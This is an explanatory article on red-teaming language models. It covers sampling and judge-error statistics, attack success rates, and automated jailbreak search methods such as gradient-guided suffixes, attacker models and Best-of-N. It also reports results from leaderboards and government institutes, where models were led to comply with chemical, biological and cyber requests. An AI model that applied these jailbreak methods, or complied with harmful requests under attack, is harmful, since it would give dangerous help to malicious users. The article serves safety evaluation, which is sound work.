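# Using adversarial attacks to find harmful outputs in deployed AI models, and what they show about ordinary use

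## How language models are tested for harmful outputs

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests and answer the rest truthfully, and the models usually do. Testing for harmful outputs means finding out when and how often they don't. Much of this testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail so that others can study the failure and fix it. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for groups that modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). The term has a looser meaning in AI. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on what a red team should look for, what access it should have or what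 it should publish.

Red teams mainly use adversarial attacks, which are deliberate searches for an input, or a change to the model, that makes a chosen failure more likely. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer a request its training should have led it to refuse. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but people deciding whether to release or rely on a model usually also want to know how likely it is to fail for users who are not attacking it.

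### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The output distribution is the set of all answers a model could give to one prompt, each with its probability. For some prompts, refusals might have a combined probability of 99.99%, with the other 0.01% going to instructions the model should never give, so a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal.

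A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token *i* the score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Suppose that at temperature 1.0 the first token of an answer begins a refusal with probability 99% and a compliant reply with probability 1%, so the odds of refusal are 99 to 1. With the same model and prompt, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 9,801 to 1, which makes the compliant opening about a hundred times rarer. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 instead reduces the odds to about 10 to 1.

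As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. In greedy decoding, the software picks that token at every step, so the same prompt should, in principle, always give the same answer. In a joint test for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, American, British and Singaporean teams described temperature zero as making the model select its most probable output. This is a fair shorthand, although picking the most likely token at each step does not guarantee the most probable answer overall. The teams recorded such settings so that they could compare their results. Testers like greedy decoding because it is repeatable and takes little compute. But it tests only one of the model's possible answers, and chat products commonly run at temperatures above zero, so users receive other answers too.

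### What a tester can vary

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe two ways to vary a safety test. A tester can vary the prompts, either by writing a wide range of them or by searching for ones that make the model fail. A tester can also vary the number of answers drawn for a single prompt. Most earlier work, they argue, varied the prompts and drew only one or a few answers to each. Such results are noisy and can give a false sense of security, since some prompts produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. But drawing many answers to a single prompt leaves every other prompt untested.

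An output-side failure is a harmful, false or unsanctioned answer or action that a model produces, even if it appears in only a small share of repeated answers to the same prompt. For example, suppose a model is asked 500 times how much pain reliever a parent should give a child of a certain weight. It answers correctly 499 times and misplaces the decimal point the 500th time. The wrong dose is an output-side failure, even though a tester who asked ten times would probably not have seen it.

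Ordinary inputs are prompts and tasks of the kind real users send without trying to make the model fail, such as a request to shorten a cover letter. This category is narrower than "harmless prompts". Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts) on what they call "safe" queries, which do not try to elicit anything harmful. They used leading queries because a typical safe prompt so rarely produces either failure that they could not have checked their estimates against brute-force sampling. Their rates therefore apply to leading prompts, and they name a realistic model of users' safe prompts as a valuable next step.

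The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that a judge, either a person or another program, marks one sampled answer to a given prompt as a failure. The ordinary failure rate is the average of that probability over the prompts sent in ordinary use. An attack usually gives information about the per-prompt probability for prompts that ordinary users may never send.

### Who does the testing, and with what access

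Britain's main government tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with over 100 technical staff. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Developers share unreleased models with AISI voluntarily, and politics can interfere. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release but has now dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

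The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

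The US center's position has since become less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The center still works on evaluation methods, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide until February 22. A separate, classified US process covers the cyber capabilities of models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards for this process and decides which models meet them. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)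 criticizes this overlap. Developers of models that meet the standards can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. Outsiders can currently check little of this American testing.

The two institutes also belong to an international network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network has also completed its first best-practice guide.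 According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers sampling settings and scoring criteria because two institutes that differ on either can get different failure rates from the same model.

Developers do most of the red teaming themselves, or hire people to do it. In the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, the testers were subject-matter experts, crowdworkers or event attendees, or other language models. The choice of testers affected the findings. Crowdworkers had limited time, and some kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, so harder areas may have gone untested. The number of successful attacks in such an exercise depends as much on where the testers spent their time as on where the model is weak.

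Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also evaluate models before release, usually at a developer's invitation and on a short schedule. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. Those authors sort model access into black-box (the tester sends prompts and reads outputs), gray-box (the tester also sees some internals, such as token probabilities) and white-box (full access, including the ability to retrain the model). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The usual arrangements look roughly like this:

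| Access | What the tester can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface or programming interface (API) | Send prompts and read answers | Anyone after release; most outside evaluators before it |
| Reasoning text | Read the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer | Developers; some outside evaluators |
| Model with safeguards reduced or removed | Query a version that seldom refuses, or that runs without filters | Developers; CAISI frequently; some expert red teams |
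| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | Inspect and alter the model itself | Developers; anyone, if the developer has published the weights |

The claims a tester can support depend on their level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that query limits can keep an outside team from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. This matters most when the failure is rare. Token probabilities reduce the noise in an estimate, but black-box testers do not see them. Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare failures efficiently requires the model's weights, so an outside team cannot apply it to a closed commercial model without the developer's help. Developers have reasons to limit access, since deeper access could expose trade secrets or give a malicious evaluator a model that refuses nothing. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and legal agreements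 can probably contain these risks, though they concede that some privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

### The model and the system around it

The public usually uses a language model through a product, which adds standing instructions from the developer, filters that screen prompts and answers, and often tools such as web search or the ability to run code. The same model can be used in many products with different additions. For this reason, the first questions in the bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up for red teams are which version of the model is being tested and which guardrails are already in place.

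Testers need a version of the model without filters to find the worst it could do, because filters can hide it. To measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, they need to include the filters, since users have them too. Suppose a model produces a forbidden answer once in 10,000 ordinary prompts, and an output filter stops 99 of every 100 such answers. The system then fails once in a million prompts. This estimate holds only if the 99% was measured on the kind of bad answer that ordinary prompts produce, and the filter's rate on answers to well-known jailbreaks may be different.

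A system can also fail in ways the model alone would not. For example, a model with access to a file system can delete a customer's files, which it could not do if it only wrote text. According to AISI's summary, the Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators testing whole systems to build realistic environments and choose metrics that cover both the result and the steps that led to it.

### What one failure in a million means

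One in a million sounds negligible until one counts the prompts. Take a system with an ordinary failure rate of *p* = 0.000001 that receives *n* = 1,000,000 prompts a day. The expected number of failures per day is

*n* × *p* = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

If the failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If a language model fails on one in a million prompts and receives a million prompts a day, it averages one failure a day. About 37% of days pass without a failure, and about 26% bring two or more. Angell and colleagues make the same calculation in a footnote but treat the expected number of failures as equal to the probability of at least one. The two are nearly equal when the expected number is far below one, but here the expected number is one and the probability is about 63%. People now send language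 models billions of prompts a day, and at the same rate, one billion prompts would produce an average of a thousand failures.

The failure rate is an average, so very different models can have the same rate. One model might have a one-in-a-million chance of answering any prompt badly, while another might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Repeatedly sampling answers to any single prompt would eventually reveal a failure in the first model. In the second, it would reveal one only if the tester had chosen a failing prompt, and a search over inputs is better suited to finding such prompts. A tester who sends either model 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary prompts and reads one answer to each has about a 1% chance of seeing any failure.

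## Defining the failure and checking the judge that detects it

Before sending any prompts, a test team has to decide what it wants to be able to claim afterwards. It could set out to show that a failure exists, that a determined attacker can reach it at a given cost, or that ordinary users will meet it less than once in *N* prompts. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
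|---|---|
| The failure exists | One output that people confirm as a failure, with the prompt and settings that produced it |
| A determined attacker can reach it at a given cost | The share of harmful requests that succeed within a stated budget of attempts, computing and access |
| Ordinary users meet it less than once in *N* prompts | A large sample of ordinary prompts, sent to the system as users receive it, and an upper limit on the failure rate that allows for failures the judge missed |

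The easiest claim to support is that a model can produce a harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that much red teaming aims only at this kind of "existence proof" and doesn't need statistics. A claim about attackers does need statistics, and the team has to decide which outputs count as success, which harmful requests the attacker might want answered, and what the attacker has to work with. The team cannot use an attacker's prompts to estimate the rate of harmful outputs in ordinary use.

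### Choosing what counts as a failure

Testers often move straight from a vague idea such as "unsafe" to a list of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one of the ten, might for seven and would not for two. A high attack success rate on such prompts partly reflects acceptable answers.

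The team also has to decide whether an answer must be correct to count as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, people rated answers by how far the model complied, so malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful. This standard suits a test of whether a model refuses. Testing whether an answer would help someone do harm requires an expert to check that the instructions work, which costs far more per answer.

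Failures take less effort to find with safeguards off, but only tests with them on can support a claim about ordinary use. A team that can run the filters separately on saved prompts and answers can measure the failure rate with and without them from one set of outputs.

Single answers are easy to sample by the thousand and fairly easy to grade. Long tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, are closer to how people use agents, but the failure may be one step among hundreds, so the team has to say whether its failure rate is per step or per task. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, measured its judge's misses per type of defect but its flags per turn of conversation. Because these units didn't match, the study could correct its failure rate only to within an order of magnitude.

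Many judges return a score, so the team must also choose the score at which an output counts as a failure. To detect harmful answers, Angell and colleagues used the trained judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judge gave each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. For sycophancy and hallucination, a general-purpose model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An answer counted only if both scores were at least 50, with the coherence minimum keeping out gibberish.

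A lower threshold catches more borderline failures but also flags more acceptable answers. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared StrongREJECT's judgments with human ones at a threshold of 0.5, which flags answers that Angell and colleagues would have passed. Thresholds also do not carry over between judges. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding agents at work, from 1 to 10. Some models were consistently harsher than others, so a 7 from one may be a 5 from another. A team should settle on the judge, its instructions and the threshold before seeing any results, since otherwise it can pick the threshold that gives the rate it hoped for.

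### Why judge errors swamp rare failures

Suppose a team collects 1,000,000 outputs from a system that fails once in 100,000, so that the set contains 10 failures. Its judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs:

true flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the flags are real failures. A team that reported the flagged share as the failure rate would put it at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The judge still classifies 99.9% of the outputs correctly, and it would do very well in an attack test. If half of the million outputs were failures, it would raise 450,000 true flags and 500 false ones.

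In general, if *p* is the true failure rate, *c* the share of failures the judge catches and *f* the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags, the expected flagged share is

*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

As *p* approaches zero, the flagged share approaches *f*, and nearly every flag is a mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the failure rate at which the bias changes direction. In the notation used here, the flagged share is too high whenever *p* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *c*). For the judge in the example, this threshold is about 1%.

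A judge can also miss failures, which makes the reported rate too low. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Zero flags therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate unless people have measured what share of failures the judge misses. This matters most for claims about ordinary use, where zero flags is the result a developer hopes to report.

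### How well automated judges agree with people

Researchers who compare automated judges with people usually find larger errors than those in the example. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, four established safety judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Changing the threshold did not fix this for the judge whose threshold results the paper reports in most detail.

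This result is about hard cases, because people labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may grade better. But the study covers the kind of answer that an attack test flags. Beyer and colleagues found something similar when they had two people grade 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. The graders confirmed 59% of the flags on single answers, and 54% where the judge had flagged only one of many answers to the same prompt.

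How often a judge agrees with people also varies by language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by government institutes from the international network of a judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model had opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning. Disagreement was higher on records of agents carrying out tasks. UK AISI gives average rates of about 23% and 28% for two judges, which were more lenient than people in most languages.

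Judges are also better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). The same study warns against raw agreement scores. If one output in 100 is harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time, so a team needs to measure the judge's misses and false flags separately. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an answer could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data.

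### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for people to review the flags. In the example, they would read about 1,009 outputs instead of a million, which would take roughly 34 hours at two minutes each. But reviewers also make mistakes. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags, 50 of them would remain alongside the nine real failures, so at least one more person has to check every flag the first reviewer confirms.

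Reviewing flagged outputs also won't reveal the failure that the judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. It is more practical to run the judge on known failures and count how many it catches. Attacks are a convenient source of these, but failures in ordinary use may look different, and the judge may catch a larger or smaller share of them.

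A second automated judge costs much less than human review, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of answers overall but on only 17% of those that the other three had all misjudged. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, counting only outputs that both flagged would leave about eight real failures and one false flag. But if it repeated even a tenth of the first judge's false flags, 100 of them would remain.

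The team can also correct the rate arithmetically. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from imperfect tests reverses the calculation above:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the example, the formula gives (0.001009 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00001, which is the true rate of 1 in 100,000. It recovers the true rate only because the example supplies the judge's exact error rates. If the team had estimated the false-flag rate at 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the formula would have given a negative failure rate. To estimate a false-flag rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, people would have to label about ten million safe outputs, and a team able to label that many would not need the judge.

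The correction is more useful for common failures. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-labeled answers were enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. They suggest labeling a small pilot set first, then using the remaining labels to measure whichever type of judge error adds more uncertainty. When failures are rare, false flags nearly always add more, so most of the labels should go to safe outputs.

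Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. The test uses a small set of human-labelled outputs to estimate the judge's error rates. It then calculates the share of outputs the judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the permitted limit, and passes the model only if the share the judge actually flags is lower by a margin, which is larger when there are few human labels. The paper also derives the condition under which this test beats using the human labels alone. If the true failure rate is close to the limit, the judge in the example meets that condition only for failure rates above roughly 1 in 700. The simulations used a limit of 25%, and the researchers warn that the approximations may be less precise for rare failures.

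Both uses of the formula assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labeled set and on the outputs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of labels for several models depends on this assumption, and that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judge accuracy changed with both the attack and the target model, which is good reason to doubt the assumption in attack tests. A team should therefore plan to collect new labels for each new model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical framework for assessing automated graders and their biases, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that RAND has released for testing judges.

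When failures are rare, the judge works best as a first filter. The team sets a low threshold for flagging so that the judge misses few failures, accepts many false flags, and pays people to read the flagged outputs.

### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, but papers differ in how many tries they allow per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 answers to each request and needed only one success, while the older method got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison cannot show which method is better. Beyer and colleagues list how many answers well-known attacks sample and grade, which ranges from one per request to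 as many as 10,000.

Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a published comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to the model Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0. Their judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The published comparison had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for its best jailbreak, though it used a somewhat different judge.

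More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a model refuses a request 1,000 times and the judge has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards. Beyer and colleagues found a smaller effect. With 50 answers per prompt, correction lowered one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs contained several flagged answers. Requiring more than one flagged answer per request is therefore a simple safeguard, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several.

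Even with the same requests, number of tries and judge, two models' measured success rates may not be comparable, because the judge can make different errors on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For one model, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers, so the measured rate is 46%. An earlier study found a similar problem in practice, as its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

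Success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable as published. A fair comparison needs the same requests, number of tries and definition of success, along with judge error rates measured separately for each model and attack. Many papers do not give enough detail for a reader to check whether these conditions were met. No common rule covers this yet, since the international network's best-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover red-team testing. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". A team that wants to know which of two models is easier to attack should test both itself under one protocol and keep all the outputs so that others can regrade them.

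## Searching for prompts that make a model fail

Once a team has defined the failure and measured its judge's errors, it needs prompts that produce the failure. It can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. Automated red teaming is therefore a search. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, divides this search into three parts: a space of possible inputs, a goal, and an operation that leads from one input to the next.

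The goal usually takes the form of a score. The search proposes an input, sends it to the target model, scores the answer and uses the score to choose the next input. It stops when the judge flags a failure or the budget runs out. A careless score can mislead the search. Lin and colleagues note that, in an influential 2023 attack paper, Zou and colleagues judged success by the absence of stock phrases such as "I am sorry", a test that a nonsense answer would pass.

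The main families of search differ in the access they need and in what they give the tester at the end:

| Search | Access | What it returns | When it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token replacement | Weights | A string to add to a request, often unreadable | At a success or a fixed number of steps | Computing time |
| Attacker model that rewrites its prompt | Prompts and answers | A readable prompt, usually for one request | At a success or a query limit | Queries to the attacker, target and judge |
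| Repeated random variation | Prompts and answers | A variant that worked at least once | At a success or a fixed number of tries | Queries, sometimes thousands per request |
| Trained investigator model | Token probabilities during training | A model that writes many different prompts | When the training budget runs out | Training, after which each prompt is cheap |
| Human experts | Prompts and answers, sometimes more | A technique that often works on many requests | At a success or when time runs out | Skilled labor |

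### Automated searches from 2023 to early 2025

Zou and colleagues' method adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string to raise the probability that the model begins its answer in a chosen, compliant way. The search uses the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible token swap would raise that probability. It tests a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The strings sometimes also worked on other model families, as Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) recount in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. A tester without the target's weights can therefore search on an open model and try the result on the target, though it may not work. Gradient search is still useful when a team has the weights, and researchers have adapted it to estimate the probability of rare answers.

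Also in 2023, Chao and colleagues replaced the gradient with a second language model. This attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker uses the answer and score to write a new prompt. The method often got harmful answers from the models of the time in fewer than 20 queries. Later versions tried several attacks at once and dropped the weak ones, or spread the request over several messages. These searches don't need access to the target's internals, and they produce readable prompts, which help developers understand the weakness.

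Trying many random variations of a prompt, as in the Best-of-N attack, is even simpler. Each try is independent of the others, so a tester can run thousands at once. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) reported success on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o with up to 10,000 tries per request, though a judge that wrongly flags harmless outputs as harmful can inflate such figures.

These searches start again for every request. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, do most of the computation in advance by training an investigator model to write the prompts. The investigator first learns to generate a prompt that could have produced a given answer. Further training rewards prompts that make the target model more likely to give the wanted answer, then encourages strategies the investigator has not yet used. The researchers used it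 to find jailbreaks and prompts that led to false statements. Training requires the target's token probabilities, so the method suits open models best.

Lin and colleagues find that automated search methods scale well but often lack diversity, while people discover new strategies by trial and error. They suggest combining the two, so that human strategies direct the search and the prompts it finds lead to new strategies.

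### What testers use now

Current tools do combine them. Dheekonda and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, describe an agent that takes a goal in plain language and chooses among more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 ways of scoring the answer. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours. In their case study, about 85% of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded. Scout is an open model from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about commercial systems with several layers of filters. AISI has automated attacks on the safeguard filters of the best-defended systems.

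The most fully documented recent search is Timm, Struppek and colleagues' *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In July 2026 they tested four leading models through the developers' APIs, with the developers' safeguards in place. They built their attacks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The team drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million valid combinations, and one experienced red-teamer wrote another 500.

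Both lists were static, meaning no attack changed in response to the target's answers. The team left out adaptive searches because running them for so many attacks and requests would have taken too many resources. The results therefore show how well the safeguards resist common, prepared attacks, and an attacker who adapts may do better.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Sending all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the team tested in stages:

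1. It tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least four succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required half to succeed.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold.

The first stage takes 60,000 prompts per model and discards few good attacks. An attack with a 75% chance of success on each request passes about 97% of the time, while one with a 10% chance passes about 0.5% of the time.

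The judge probably made the final count too low. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the combined judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold, and one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fall below it.

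| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-written attacks | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses do not affect the ranking, because it missed similar shares of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Grok. They could not check this for Claude or GPT models, whose labeled answers included no successful attacks. Still, judge errors of this size could not plausibly explain the gap between zero and hundreds.

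The expert red-teamer's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. Attacks from both lists worked best in the same domains, so random search showed where the two models were weak but greatly understated how weak they were.

As a baseline, the team also sent each request ten times without an attack. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

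### The price of an attack

A price is easier to interpret than a success rate, since it puts the number of tries and the cost of each into one figure. But the $58 for Grok is an average, the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who tests candidates one by one and stops at the first confirmed success. In outline, the estimate is

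cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate.

It also corrects for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks, because the versions are close together in the space of attacks.

By this measure, a universal jailbreak for a single domain costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini outside biology, where the search found none for either model. These figures assume that the attacker first screens each candidate with eight attempts. An attacker who put every candidate through the full test of 103 attempts would pay $719 to $954 for Grok. The price depends on the attacker's method, but the models' ranking by cost stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

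*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, goes further than the technical report by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a price of "more than $14,200" in every domain. The search found no successful attacks on them, so the team calculated this lower limit as if the attacks tested had included about three successes, the most consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. Grok and Gemini have the same limit in biology, so the figure can't rank the models that share it. It applies only to someone searching the same kinds of attack with FAR.AI's tools. An adaptive attacker might pay less, and someone who had to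 build the tools first would pay more.

All four models now have successors. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, covers newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results up to December 2026. The tracker reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would mean one break in about 71 attempts on average. This doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Gray Swan counts single breaks, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a domain.

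Gray Swan's November 2026 competition is a better guide to what people can do when they adapt their attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 succeeded at least once, so a small team of average testers could easily fail to break a model that others can.

### How long experts take

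UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It has measured how hard they are to find by how long its expert red-teamers take. That time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, reports that one model took about ten minutes to break and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. This is the source of AISI's widely repeated figure of a 40-fold increase in the time needed to break a model. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the testers broke the older model with a public attack they already knew but had to find an attack for the newer one.

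The type of harm mattered about as much as the model. Attackers needed around five hours to get one model to comply with requests about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Reports should give the type of harm along with the time, because a single figure for each model would hide this variation. Davies also saw much less progress in protecting models when attackers have the weights, since they can remove the safeguards altogether.

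Davies attributes the improvement more to targeted work by developers, such as separate filters and extra training, than to smarter models. In data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on a graduate-level science test were only slightly harder to break. The science score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The more recent *Adversarial Tales* (F5 Labs, July 2026) reports a similar pattern among the latest flagship models, whose average performance ranged from roughly 38% to 53% while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 to 93.

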